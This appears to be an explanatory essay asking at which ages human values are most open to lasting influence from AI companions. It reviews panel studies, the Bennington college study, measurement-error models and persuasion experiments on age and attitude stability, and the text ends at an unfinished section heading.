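# At Which Ages Are Human Values Most Open to Lasting Influence from AI Companions?

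## What lasting influence on values means and how it is measured

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether it was built for that or is a general chatbot. Suppose a 14-year-old, a 20-year-old, a 45-year-old and a 75-year-old all talk daily with the same companion. Whose values will differ most after ten years?

A 14-year-old will change a good deal by age 24, with or without an AI companion. To measure the companion's influence, researchers would need to compare the person's values at 24 with the values they would have held without those conversations, which nobody can observe. Companions are also too new for anyone to have watched many users age by ten years. Researchers do have about a century of work on when people's views shift and when they settle, most of it on political and social questions, and a few years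 of experiments on how far AI systems change minds. The older work is easy to misread because researchers often measured how much people's answers changed and drew conclusions about how open those people were to change.

### Values, attitudes and beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "belief" to mean roughly anything a person takes to be true, for example that burglaries in their town have doubled. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a party, a policy or a group. The same person may approve of cameras on every street. A value is a broad aim that a person treats as important across situations, in this case security. After seeing the police figures, the person might drop the belief, and perhaps their approval of the cameras, but still care about security as much as before.

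Schwartz (2022) distinguishes ten broad values, and most researchers now use his scheme or something close to it. He emphasises that people rank their values. Almost everybody values both security and freedom, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict. A change in values is therefore mostly a change in their ranking. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with those that serve similar motives side by side and those that conflict on opposite sides. Security, conformity and tradition are opposite self-direction and stimulation, while power and achievement are opposite benevolence and universalism, his name for concern with the welfare of all people and of nature. Drawing on experiments, Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) conclude in *Attitudes and Values* that when researchers shift one value, its neighbours move the same way and its opposites move the other way. Someone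 who nudges a person towards security may therefore also nudge them away from independence.

People usually think of values as deeper than attitudes and therefore harder to change. That is probably right over years, but Hanel and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attack on the value of equality changed people's attitudes to affirmative action (preference for disadvantaged groups in hiring or admissions) more than a direct attack on those attitudes did. The proposed explanation is that people seldom have to defend their values, so they have few defences ready. Whether such a shift lasts is a separate question. Most of the classic research on age concerns attitudes, so applying its findings to values requires separate evidence.

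### Exposure, susceptibility and persistence

Lasting influence depends on how much influence reaches a person (exposure), how far a given amount of it moves the person's views (susceptibility), and how much of that change remains after months or years (persistence). An age group can rank high on one of these and low on another.

In a hypothetical example, a 20-year-old has ten long conversations in which the companion favors one view. Each conversation moves the person's values 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and a fifth of the total change remains ten years later, which is 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6 points. A 75-year-old has only four such conversations and also moves 0.3 points each time, but keeps three-fifths of the change, which is 4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.72 points. The older person has the larger lasting change despite having fewer than half as many conversations.

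The multiplication is too simple. A tenth conversation probably changes people's values less than the first did. More importantly, higher susceptibility may mean lower persistence. If a companion can easily change someone's values this year, a friend, a teacher or a different companion can easily change them back next year. High openness leads to lasting influence mainly when openness falls soon afterwards, so how openness changes over a whole life matters as well as how high it is at any one age.

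### Four models of openness over a lifetime

*Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (Visser and Krosnick, 1998) sets out the main proposals about that shape. Its curves run from age 18 to 88, so applying the models to a 10-year-old is extrapolation.

In the impressionable-years model, openness is high in late adolescence and early adulthood, then drops steeply and stays low and flat through age 80. The usual explanation is that young people meet the adult world all at once, through experiences such as first votes, full-time work and perhaps military service. The model is vague about childhood. A 10-year-old may be very open to influence or may simply have few political opinions to change.

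The increasing-persistence model has no cliff. Openness starts at its highest and falls gradually all the way, because experience accumulates and because people settle among others who think as they do. A 45-year-old is less open than a 20-year-old and more open than a 75-year-old. (The name refers to attitudes in general growing firmer. It does not refer to the persistence of one particular influence.)

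In the life-stages model, openness to persuasion follows a U-shaped curve, high in youth, low in middle age and higher again towards 80. Visser and Krosnick mention several possible causes of the late rise, including the deaths of friends who shared one's views, changes of role such as retirement, and a weaker ability to argue back. Eaton, Visser and colleagues (2009) propose in *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course* that middle-aged people resist persuasion partly because they hold positions of power in which others expect them to be firm.

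Under the lifelong-openness model, people's openness to change may rise or fall with age but never comes near zero. Writers often present the model as a flat line, with people equally open at 10 and at 80, but Visser and Krosnick treat that as a separate claim, which they call perpetual susceptibility and use as a sort of null hypothesis. Someone can therefore accept both lifelong openness and the life-stages curve. The main rival to lifelong openness is an older view that childhood fixes a person's basic outlook and little changes it afterward.

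If all four companion users had equal exposure, the impressionable-years model would make the 20-year-old look most open to lasting influence, because the impressionable period is under way and will have ended by 30. The 14-year-old's values may change just as much, but most of that period is still ahead, which leaves plenty of time for other people to undo the effect. On the increasing-persistence model, the youngest user changes most and the oldest retains changes best, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. On the life-stages model, the 75-year-old also changes easily, but it is uncertain how long the change would last, because openness is still rising at that age. If the line is flat, age makes no difference, and if exposure differs, the heaviest user changes most.

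### What panel studies measure

To choose between the models, researchers need panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions repeatedly over time. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) used a Dutch panel in which 1,599 people rated their values seven times between 2008 and 2020. Panels lose participants over time. About 6,700 people answered in 2008, and the 1,599 who answered every time were older on average (50.0 against 46.3 years).

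"Change" in such data can mean several things. In the invented table below, five people rate the importance of security from 1 to 10, then rate it again ten years later under two scenarios.

| Person | At the start | Ten years on, scenario A | Ten years on, scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Carla | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Dev | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Eva | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| **Average** | **5** | **5** | **7** |

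Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the group's average. In scenario A the average stays the same, although all five people move up or down, by 2.8 points on average. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their position relative to one another. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 1 means that everyone kept their place and 0 means that the old ranking does not predict the new one. The correlation is −0.2 in scenario A. In scenario B everyone rises by two points, so the average rises but the correlation is 1.

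If an AI companion nudged all its users' values the same way, the result would look like scenario B, and a researcher who checked only rank-order stability would conclude that their values had not changed. If it pushed each user further in the direction they already leaned, it could widen the differences between users without changing the average or the ranking.

Researchers also check whether each person still ranks the same values highest and lowest. Leijen and colleagues correlated each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.48 among Millennials (about 21 years old at the start), 0.56 in Generation X, 0.64 among baby boomers and 0.62 in the oldest generation. The youngest adults therefore changed their priorities most, though there were only 106 of them. Scores also varied widely within generations. The lowest in each was about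 −0.9 or below, which means that at least one person had either nearly reversed their priorities or filled in one of the questionnaires carelessly.

### Age, birth cohort and historical period

Even a good panel study leaves open why people of different ages differ. Gelman (2009), in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, discusses a graph of American party loyalty in 2006, in which people in their mid-forties were the most Republican. They may have formed their loyalties under Presidents Carter and Reagan and kept them, which would be a cohort effect (a cohort is the people born in the same period). Or Americans of every generation may drift towards the Republicans in middle age and away again later, which would be an age effect. The year also matters, because the Republicans were on the defensive in 2006 and the whole electorate leaned towards the Democrats.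 Gelman suggests drawing the same graph for 2002. If the most Republican people were four years younger then, the cohort explanation is more likely; if they were the same age, the age explanation is more likely.

Repeating the survey only partly helps, because age always equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth. *Age Period Cohort analysis* (Bell, 2020) illustrates the problem with two imaginary worlds. In the first, an outcome rises by one point for each year of age, each calendar year and each later year of birth. In the second, it rises by two points for each calendar year, and age and year of birth have no effect. Both worlds produce identical data. For someone born in 1980 and surveyed in 2010, the first gives 30 + 2010 + 1980 = 4020 and the second gives 2 × 2010 = 4020. The results also match for everyone else in the survey, so no statistical technique can distinguish the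 two worlds without an assumption from outside the data.

*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) explains that a single survey cannot separate age from cohort, while a study that follows one cohort cannot separate age from period. The Dutch values data illustrate both problems. Younger generations valued hedonism (pleasure and a comfortable life) more than older ones, which in a single survey could look like an effect of ageing. Over twelve years, however, hedonism did not change within any generation, so Leijen and colleagues attributed the difference to generation. That is the natural reading, but it is also possible that ageing lowered hedonism while period effects raised it by the same amount.

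The same difficulty affects measures of openness. Visser and Krosnick note that 18% of Americans aged 18 to 24 had completed at least a year of college in 1952 and 45% in 1993. If education makes people harder to sway on politics, as some studies suggest, then differences in openness between young and old people in the 1990s would partly reflect schooling rather than age. The gap between cohorts may be even wider with AI companions, because today's 14-year-olds are growing up with chatbots, while today's 75-year-olds first encountered them late in life.

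Fosse and Winship show that data can reveal bends in an age curve but not its overall tilt, which limits how well data can distinguish the four models. The impressionable-years curve, for example, drops and then runs flat. Tilting its right-hand end upwards turns it into the life-stages curve, while tilting it downwards makes it look much more like increasing persistence. Researchers therefore have to fix the tilt by assumption. *Not Your Mama's Ideology (But Close)*, a study of how political beliefs line up in postcommunist Europe, assumes that ageing has no significant effect of its own. That is a reasonable choice, but it means readers can't learn anything about ageing from the result.

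### Why a changed answer does not prove openness

Suppose a panel finds that 20-year-olds change their answers more than 45-year-olds do. It is tempting to conclude that the young are easier to persuade. Some of the difference may be noise, though, from people who misread a question or pick an answer almost at random, and researchers have ways to correct for part of that. Some of it may be real but temporary. As *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* points out, settled opinions need not be unchanging ones: a person may answer differently from one wave to the next and keep returning to the same baseline. (Sociologists call this pattern settled dispositions, and contrast it with active updating, in which experience moves the baseline itself.)

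Differences in exposure are harder to account for. A 20-year-old who has just left home, changed friends and started work has had far more occasion to change than a 45-year-old who has been in the same job and marriage for fifteen years. Visser and Krosnick discuss a 1991 study by Tyler and Schuller, who tried to account for this by asking people about experiences that might have changed their views. Younger adults had had some of these experiences more often. Yet the link between how good or bad the experience was and the person's later attitude was strongest among the oldest people, which Tyler and Schuller took as a sign that older people were more susceptible to change. Visser and Krosnick were not convinced, because people with a poor opinion of something may behave in ways that bring on bad experiences, or may remember their experiences as worse than they were. If older people do this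 more, the link would look strong even if nobody had changed their mind.

The cleaner method is to give people of every age the same challenge to their views and measure how much each person's views change, as Visser and Krosnick did by telephone. Because this holds exposure constant, it comes much closer to measuring susceptibility, but an answer given moments after an argument can't show whether the change lasts. Long panel studies can follow a change for decades, but they can't distinguish a 45-year-old who resists influence from one whom nobody has seriously tried to influence for years. A daily AI companion might expose the second person to the first serious attempt in years.

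## 1928 to 1989: the finding that young adults change most

Researchers usually trace the impressionable-years model to *The Problem of Generations*, an essay that the Hungarian sociologist Karl Mannheim published in Germany in 1928 and that appeared in English in 1952. The essay contains no survey data, and its argument is less tidy than the model others later took from it.

### Mannheim and the layers of experience

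Mannheim imagines a society whose members live forever and have no successors. They would probably keep whatever outlook they first settled on, so they would have to learn to forget. Real societies forget through births and deaths, because each new generation meets the culture without its elders' habits. He calls such a meeting "fresh contact". Individuals can also have fresh contact when their surroundings change, as when an adolescent leaves home, a peasant moves to town, or someone emigrates or rises in social class. Openness therefore depends partly on what happens to a person, whatever their age, although Mannheim thinks a new generation's fresh contact can be far more radical.

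In this account, age matters because first impressions harden into a "natural view of the world", and later experiences take their meaning from whether they confirm or contradict it. Someone who grows up in a strict religious home and then spends forty years arguing against religion is still, in a sense, shaped by that home. Young people are still forming their view of the world, whereas old people can fit almost every new experience into the one they already have.

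Mannheim thought that at around 17, people begin to question the attitudes they have absorbed. Before that they mostly take in attitudes without noticing, and he thought this mattered more than anything adults teach deliberately. He took a second age, 25, from the French linguist Antoine Meillet, who held that a person's spoken language and dialect stop changing by then. Mannheim treated accent as an outward sign of how far someone's basic outlook had set. That is a guess by analogy, but the 2026 essay *How are an individual's political values formed?* still gives 17 to 25 as the theory's years of greatest openness.

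Later writers cite Mannheim as a founder of the impressionable-years model, but half of his argument supports the rival view that a person's basic outlook forms in childhood. He thought that radical youth groups changed only the top layer of their minds, the part open to conscious reflection, and left the deeper layers unchanged. If attitudes belong to the top layer and values to the deeper ones (his essay does not use these terms), a 20-year-old's political attitudes could still be very open to change after their values had largely set.

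He also denied that young people lean in any particular direction. Some German student associations of his day were less progressive than the old liberals. *How are an individual's political values formed?* raises a related difficulty for the modern theory. Americans who grew up between 1995 and 2010 lived through the same national events, yet they include far-right extremists, committed egalitarians and many people who want nothing to do with politics. This is probably partly because daily life differed so much between classes, regions and races. To study the effect of daily surroundings, researchers needed a group of young people who had all moved into the same new environment.

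### The Bennington women

Theodore Newcomb, an American social psychologist, found such a group when he took a job in 1934 at Bennington, a new, experimental women's college in rural Vermont. *Theodore Mead Newcomb* (Converse, 1994) describes students from genteel and often deeply conservative families who came together during the Depression, when many Americans were interested in radical reform. Newcomb asked everyone who attended between 1935 and 1938 to take part, and measured their political and economic views repeatedly.

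In a straw poll on the 1936 presidential election, reported in Newcomb's *Personality and Social Change* (1943), 62% of first-year students, 43% of second-year students and 15% of juniors and seniors chose the Republican, Alf Landon. The poll compared different students, so it does not prove on its own that anyone changed. The repeated measurements are better evidence. According to *Political Attitudes over the Lifespan* (Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, 1991), the women became more liberal as they went through college, whichever year they had entered. The college as a whole also became more liberal over those years, so some of the change was probably a period effect. Conservative students may also have dropped out more often, although Newcomb did not think this explained the result.

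Vassar, an older women's college in New York State, offers a rough comparison for judging whether the same change could have happened to rich young women anywhere in 1936. Vassar's *October 19, 1936* (1936), an entry in the college's chronology, records a straw poll in which 60% of the students who voted chose Landon and 28% chose Franklin Roosevelt. Vassar's students as a whole thus voted much like Bennington's newest arrivals. Vassar's faculty favoured Roosevelt, so liberal teachers were apparently not enough to persuade the students. However, the two colleges may have attracted different kinds of students.

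Bennington was small and close-knit, and its faculty was almost uniformly non-conservative. Progressive ideas circulated well outside the social science courses and carried status. The less conservative students were more often leaders and had closer friendships. According to Converse, attitudes changed most among the students who were most involved in college life and most respected by their peers. Newcomb argued that these women had made the college their reference group, a group that people use as a standard of comparison or a source of norms. Hyman (1960) notes that Newcomb also gave personality a role, since it helps determine whether people keep the allegiances they grew up with and which new ones they adopt.

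Many students kept the politics they brought from home. In the analysis by Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, about 60% of the women from conservative families stayed Republican, while about 90% of those from liberal families stayed liberal. The first figure seems high compared with the 1936 poll, presumably because it includes women who had only just arrived. Students were far more likely to share the college's politics if their parents did too.

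Newcomb also contributed to the influence he was measuring. Converse mentions that Newcomb had joined the Socialist Party in the early 1930s and helped to organise student political groups at Bennington. The change in the students was still real, but some of the people around them were unusually determined to influence them.

### Fifty years later

Newcomb studied the same women again around 1960, when they were in middle age. Their views had stayed impressively stable, and Converse adds that this was as true of the women who had become liberal at college as of those who had arrived liberal.

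The correlations show a similar pattern. The women's scores correlate at about 0.42 between 1935 and 1938, and at about 0.50 between 1938 and 1960. Their positions relative to one another therefore changed more in three years of college than in the next twenty-two years. If this change happened at a steady rate within each period, the correlation fell by about 25% a year during college and about 3% a year afterwards. These rates overstate the contrast, because careless or random answers lower a correlation by roughly the same proportion whether the interviews are three years apart or twenty-two, but a large difference probably remains.

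Newcomb died in December 1984, while he and the social psychologist Duane Alwin were finishing another round of interviews. In that year's presidential election, the Bennington women favoured the Democrat by about three to one, while other college-educated women of similar age favoured the Republican by about the same margin. People wonder whether daily contact with an AI companion could change someone's outlook for decades, and Bennington is the closest earlier case. But a companion can't supply a whole community in which someone's friendships and reputation depend on having the right views.

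It is hard to say how much of the persistence came from the college itself. Newcomb thought that many of the women later chose husbands and friends who shared their politics, and that these people kept reinforcing the change. *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (McAdam, 1989) also suggests that social ties help sustain political change. It compared 212 people who took part in Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi, with 118 who had applied but did not go. Their applications showed that the two groups had similar attitudes beforehand. The participants were more politically active afterwards and remained so in the long run, and those who kept in touch with other volunteers were the most active. The comparison group is an advantage over the Bennington study, although people who withdraw from a dangerous project may differ from those who go in ways that their applications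 don't show.

Stable political views are also fairly common in adulthood. Sears and Funk (1999), in *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions*, followed 1,272 highly intelligent Americans from about age 30 to retirement, between 1940 and 1977. Their party loyalty and ideology correlated at about 0.80 between successive measurements, taken at least ten years apart, and at 0.65 over the full 37 years. So the Bennington women did not need an exceptional college to keep their views after 1938, though they may have needed one to acquire different views in the first place.

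Newcomb studied a single college, Bennington, during a decade of economic collapse, and its students were all women and wealthy. Higher Ed Dive reports on research in *PLOS One* which found that American colleges were more likely to make women liberal in the past than they are today, so the size of the effect may be specific to its time. The bigger problem for a question about age is that the study had no middle-aged students to compare with the young ones. A middle-aged woman who spent four years at Bennington, among new friends who admired liberal views, might have changed just as much. The study is good evidence that a change made at 20 can last to 65 or beyond, but much weaker evidence that people are more open to change at 20 than at other ages.

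### Sears and the problem of inconsistent answers

In *Life-Stage Effects on Attitude Change, Especially Among the Elderly* (1981), the American political psychologist David Sears used national surveys to compare how consistently Americans of different ages answered questions about race. Young adults answered less consistently than middle-aged people, as the impressionable-years model predicts. After about 60, however, answers seemed to become less consistent again.

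This could mean that older people become open to change again, which is the life-stages model. Or they might hold the same views as before but report them less accurately, perhaps because they tire in a long interview or mishear a question. Sears's comparison could not show which explanation was right.

Nearly thirty years later, Henry and Sears (2009) returned to the subject by studying symbolic racism, a form of prejudice in which people express resentment of Black Americans through complaints about effort and fairness rather than claims of biological inferiority. They examined crystallisation, their term for how consistent people's answers to related questions are. It was already high by voting age, rose further through adulthood and declined late in life. The late decline matches the 1981 result, but the same two explanations could account for it. The high level at voting age does not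 fit the impressionable-years model well, because it suggests that this attitude, at least, was already substantially formed before 18.

Sears also attached a condition to the model that people often leave out. In his 1983 account, reprinted in *How are an individual's political values formed?*, young people are easier to change than others only under strong pressure, and without it even a 20-year-old doesn't change.

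### How to separate real change from random error

Jon Krosnick, a social psychologist, and Alwin, who was also working on the Bennington follow-up, found a way to deal with the inconsistent answers. Their 1989 paper, *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, used three panels from the American National Election Studies, which interview national samples of adults. The first two ran from 1956 to 1960 and from 1972 to 1976, with interviews every two years, and the third ran within the election year of 1980. Krosnick and Alwin divided people into seven age bands and estimated how stable political attitudes were in each. The first six bands each covered eight years, starting with ages 18 to 25, and the last covered everyone from 66 to 83.

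Their method begins from the idea that nobody can observe an attitude directly. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, define it as a latent predisposition to respond favourably or unfavourably to something. A survey records only an answer, which depends on the attitude and on chance. Two equations express this:

- answer = true attitude + random error, or yₜ = τₜ + εₜ
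- true attitude now = stability × true attitude last time + new change, or τₜ = βτₜ₋₁ + ζₜ

The first equation gives a question's reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. The second gives the stability, β. With attitudes on a standard scale, β is the correlation the researchers would have found if everyone had reported their attitudes perfectly.

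Two interviews are not enough to estimate both real change and random error. A correlation of 0.44 between the two sets of answers could mean that people answered accurately and changed a great deal, or that they answered inaccurately and hardly changed. A third interview helps because real change carries over into the next interval and random error does not. Someone who moves to the left between the first and second interviews starts the next interval from the new position, while someone who only misheard a question at the second interview starts from their original position.

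Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers correlate at 0.44 between the first and second interviews, 0.46 between the second and third, and 0.38 between the first and third. If the answers contained no measurement error and change simply accumulated, the first-to-third correlation should be about 0.44 × 0.46 = 0.20. It is nearly twice that, so the two short-interval correlations must be low largely because of error, which is counted twice when they are multiplied.

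To put a number on the error, the researchers have to assume that it is equally large every time. If the spread of true attitudes also stays the same, every interview has the same reliability, and each correlation is that reliability multiplied by the stability over the interval:

- r₁₂ = reliability × first stability = 0.44
- r₂₃ = reliability × second stability = 0.46
- r₁₃ = reliability × first stability × second stability = 0.38

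Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities and leaves the reliability, (0.44 × 0.46) / 0.38 = 0.53. Dividing 0.44 and 0.46 by the unrounded reliability gives stabilities of 0.83 and 0.86. Nearly half the variation in answers was noise, and the underlying attitudes were much steadier than the answers.

The correction can reverse a comparison between age groups. In an invented example, older people's answers correlate at 0.42 over each short interval and 0.39 over the long one. The short-interval correlations make them look slightly less stable than the first group. But their reliability is (0.42 × 0.42) / 0.39 = 0.45, so their stability is 0.42 / 0.45 = 0.93. They change their minds less than the first group does, but their correlations are lower because their answers are noisier.

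Krosnick and Alwin found that their oldest group, aged 66 to 83, gave less consistent answers over time, as Sears had seen with attitudes about race. Using a statistical model, they attributed the drop to random error rather than to greater change in attitudes. This was strong evidence against the life-stages model, although later research with other methods has revived the idea that people are more open to change in old age.

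The model can count real but short-lived changes of mind as random error. Suppose a neighbour persuades a 75-year-old to change her view in March, but she has drifted back by summer. If her panel interview falls in March, the model treats her answer as noise because the change doesn't appear in later interviews. A group that is easily swayed for short periods would therefore look much like a group that answers carelessly, and the "random error" in the oldest group could include some brief persuasion. This is tolerable for studying lasting influence, since the model is designed to detect changes that persist.

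### How large the age difference is

The table below gives stabilities averaged over the attitudes in the three panels. The last column is the share of variation in current attitudes that earlier attitudes do not account for, calculated as 1 minus the square of the stability.

| Age | Stability | Variation that earlier attitudes leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 0.85 | 28% |
| 26–33 | 0.88 | 23% |
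| 34 and over | about 0.90 to 0.94 | about 12% to 19% |

The difference between 0.85 and 0.93 means roughly twice as much unexplained change among the youngest adults, 28% against 14%. Krosnick and Alwin's two estimates of the effect of age were d = 0.21 and d = 0.20. (The statistic d expresses a difference relative to the spread of the scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.) Both descriptions are fair, because change is about twice as large among the youngest adults but still small, and the main predictor of a 24-year-old's politics is the same person's politics at 22.

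Small differences can add up, though. With a stability of 0.85 over each two-year step, stability over the eight years from 18 to 26 would be 0.85⁴ = 0.52. With 0.93, it would be 0.75. This is only an illustration, since the averages also include the 1980 panel, which had much shorter intervals, and it probably exaggerates long-term change. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, a later study that also corrects for measurement error, found a ten-year stability of 0.82 for adults' views on social issues, whereas five two-year steps at 0.93 would give 0.70. The two studies measured different attitudes, but one plausible reason for the gap is that some people move away from their usual position and later return to it.

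Using panels from three periods also makes it less likely that we confuse the effects of age with those of cohort. People aged 18 to 25 in 1956 would have been 34 to 41 in 1972, two age bands higher. If their generation had always been more changeable than others, the second panel should have shown unusual instability among people in their late thirties, but the averages don't show this. Comparing the three panels doesn't rule out every combination of age, period and cohort effects, but it is considerably better than relying on a single panel.

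Krosnick and Alwin concluded that their results supported the impressionable-years model and disconfirmed increasing persistence. The evidence against increasing persistence comes from the older groups, where stability seems to level off instead of continuing to climb through the forties, fifties and sixties. The evidence for the impressionable-years model is less clear. Under that model, openness should drop steeply after early adulthood, but the stability estimates rise from 0.85 to 0.88 and then to 0.90 or more, which could as easily reflect a gradual decline in openness that ends in the mid-thirties.

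*Socialized to (Dis)trust?*, a study of how trust in institutions develops, cites other work by Alwin and Krosnick in which political attitudes did not become increasingly stable after 18. The difference between age groups is so small that whether a study detects it may well depend on which attitudes and panels it uses.

None of the three panels included anyone under 18. Young adults, at 0.85, were therefore the least stable adult age group, but 14-year-olds may be less stable still. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reported a stability of only 0.52 in a separate sample of adolescents. If adolescents are less stable, the ages from 18 to 25 could be the end of a decline in openness to change that began much earlier, rather than the peak.

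The panels' questions were also about politics, a narrow part of what people care about. Many 19-year-olds have barely thought about a given policy, so their first opinion about it may be easy to replace. The same people may have held firm views about loyalty or independence for years. Mannheim's layers suggest a difference like this, but election surveys include too few questions about values to test it.

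The panel data also showed that people changed but not why. Visser and Krosnick later acknowledged that most of the evidence for the impressionable-years model, including Krosnick's own earlier work, came from methods that left room for other explanations. A stability of 0.85 among young adults could reflect greater susceptibility, greater exposure or both.

Research on election campaigns gives slightly better evidence about cause, because parents and children live through the same campaign. *The End of the Solidly Democratic South* (Osborne, Sears and Valentino, 2011) summarises studies in which adolescents' views of the parties and candidates became more coherent during a presidential election year. The change was related to how much of the campaign they had followed. It did not extend to issues the campaign had not addressed, and it stopped in the quiet year afterwards. Their parents showed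 no such change. This is consistent with young people being more open to influence, but the parents had already been through many elections and may have had little left to learn about the two parties.

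## 1990 to 2023: older adults, and why the young change more

In 1991 the psychologists Tyler and Schuller published two studies of people's personal dealings with government agencies. They found that these experiences changed older people's attitudes as much as younger people's, or more, which fits the lifelong-openness model. If openness ended in the mid-twenties, a rude answer after a morning's wait at a public office should change a 65-year-old's opinion of the agency less than a 22-year-old's.

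Another result from the same research seems to contradict this. Visser and Krosnick single out Tyler and Schuller's study as one in which attitudes became steadily more stable with age, whereas most studies that correct for measurement error support the impressionable-years model. Tyler and Schuller's older participants were therefore both the most stable and the most responsive, which is possible if they have fewer experiences that could change their attitudes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of young adults and 10% of people over 65 have a memorable encounter with an agency in a given year, and that it shifts a young person's view by 1 point and an older person's by 1.5. The average shift is then 0.4 points among the young and 0.15 among the old, so older people change less even though each encounter affects them more.

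A defender of the impressionable-years model can use the same arithmetic. If older people have fewer experiences of this kind, as they may, then young people do change most, and the model describes how lives usually go. But the defender then has to give up the claim that young people are more open to change. A 65-year-old whose views are steady because little happens to her could still change them if more did.

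A better reply is that people can easily change their minds about an agency, because anyone who has just dealt with its staff has learned something about them, whatever their age. The impressionable-years model is mainly about party loyalty, racial attitudes and general outlook, and Tyler and Schuller's result provides little evidence about those. The result also depends on people's reports of their own experiences, which their existing attitudes may have influenced.

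### The same challenge at every age

Visser and Krosnick avoided that problem by challenging everyone in the same way over the telephone. In spring 1996, interviewers described an imaginary invasion to 1,511 American adults and asked whether the United States should use its military to push the invaders back. They then asked whether people would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite, and 46% said they would.

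A second experiment used a 1986 survey of 1,113 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area. People gave their views on four policies about race and heard a short counter-argument after each. Supporters of preferential college admission for Black students, for example, had to consider that it might mean fewer opportunities for qualified white applicants. Seventy-three percent said they would change their minds on at least one policy.

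Some people may have said this only to be agreeable, and young adults may be especially keen to make a good impression. In the Bay Area data, the age pattern remained after Visser and Krosnick accounted for how much people cared about being accepted. In their third experiment, nobody argued with the participants. Instead, in the winter of 1995–96, 505 adults in Ohio thought through seven possible effects of global warming, on things such as sea levels and water shortages. Interviewers asked a random subset for their overall opinion before the exercise and the rest afterwards. Those asked afterwards were about 16 percentage points more likely to call global warming bad.

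In all three experiments, young adults changed more than middle-aged people, and the fitted curve rose again in old age. The fall after youth is much more certain than the later rise. In the United Nations experiment, the curve was:

- share who change their minds = constant − 0.47a + 0.38a²

Here a is age, rescaled from 0 at 18 to 1 at 89. The curve is lowest where a = 0.47 / (2 × 0.38) = 0.62, or about age 62. By then the share has fallen about 14.5 percentage points from its level at 18. It regains only about 2.5 points by age 80 and 5.5 by 89.

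Visser and Krosnick also divided the same people into age bands, as earlier researchers had done, and the rise in old age disappeared. After adjustment for education, sex and race, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 changed their minds, compared with 49% at 26 to 35, 44% at 36 to 50, 45% at 51 to 65, and 43% at 66 and over. They argue that most people in the oldest band are near its younger end, so its average can hide a rise among the very old. This is fair, because their own curve barely rises before 80.

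But the curve is also weak evidence for the rise. If openness falls steeply and then stays flat, as in the impressionable-years model, a simple curve of this type fitted to the data will still tend to bend back upwards. Visser and Krosnick tried a more flexible equation, which did not fit significantly better. However, the sample had so few very old people that it is hard to tell the shapes apart. The bend was only marginally significant in this experiment, on a lenient one-sided test. Across all three experiments, it was statistically clear but small (d = 0.12).

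Careless answers could also produce a rise. Krosnick and Alwin had attributed older people's inconsistent answers to random error, and in two of these experiments random error would look like persuasion. An 85-year-old who answers the United Nations question at random has a 50% chance of appearing to change her mind, higher than the rate in middle age. If she answers all four Bay Area questions at random, she has a 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% chance of appearing to change her mind at least once.

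The Ohio experiment does not have this weakness, because random answers would make opinions before and after the exercise look more alike, which would hide a rise in old age rather than create one. The curve still rose in old age, so this experiment gives the best evidence of the three for the life-stages model, although it was also the smallest.

None of the experiments included anyone under 18, but Visser and Krosnick mention much earlier studies of children. The psychologist Stern reported in 1907–08 that children aged 7 to 14 were three times as susceptible as those aged 16 to 19. In 1958 Stukat reported that 8-year-olds changed nearly three times as much as 14-year-olds, with susceptibility falling steadily between those ages. These studies did not use representative samples, so the ratios are rough, but they suggest that openness is already falling well before the impressionable years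 begin.

### Is the late rise real?

Krosnick co-wrote two papers that seem to disagree about old age. Both may be right, because the 1989 paper measured whether people's views changed over months or years, while the 1998 paper measured whether people gave way when someone challenged them. Older people whose views are rarely challenged would look steady in a panel survey and still give way when challenged by telephone. The 1989 method would also miss older people who change their views for only a week.

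Visser and Krosnick found other signs that older people hold political views less firmly. An attitude is usually harder to change if the person considers it important, feels certain about it or knows a lot about the subject. In national surveys from 1984 and 1996, the importance people attached to political issues rose with age until about 45 or 50 and fell after about 65. How much they thought they knew peaked at about 55, and their certainty also rose and then fell.

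People did not seem to expect a late rise in openness. In the 1984 survey, they rated themselves less likely to change their opinions the older they were. An older person who feels immune to persuasion could therefore be wrong.

Isolation might explain the rise, but the one available test did not support this. In the Bay Area survey, the share of people living alone rose from about 16% in young adulthood to about 50% at 75 and over, yet people who lived alone were no easier to persuade. Living alone is a crude measure of isolation, since someone can live alone and have many friends. The issues were also all political. Many people lose interest in politics as they get old, and someone who gives way on foreign policy at 80 may not give way on religion or family.

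The late decline could also be due to generation rather than old age. *The Crystallization of Contemporary Racial Prejudice across the Lifespan* (Henry and Sears, 2009) checks this for symbolic racism. People who were already adults before the civil rights era might have less settled views on this newer form of prejudice because they grew up with an older one. If so, the age at which answers are most consistent should have risen as that generation grew older. Among white Americans, it was 39 both in surveys from the early 1990s and in 2000, which suggests an effect of age.

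The stability of these attitudes over two years peaked at about age 40, but the margin of error for that peak extended to 73, so a clear decline appears only among the very old. Each person in that panel answered only twice, which is too few times to separate real change from careless answers, so the study does not settle the old dispute.

### Power and resistance in middle age

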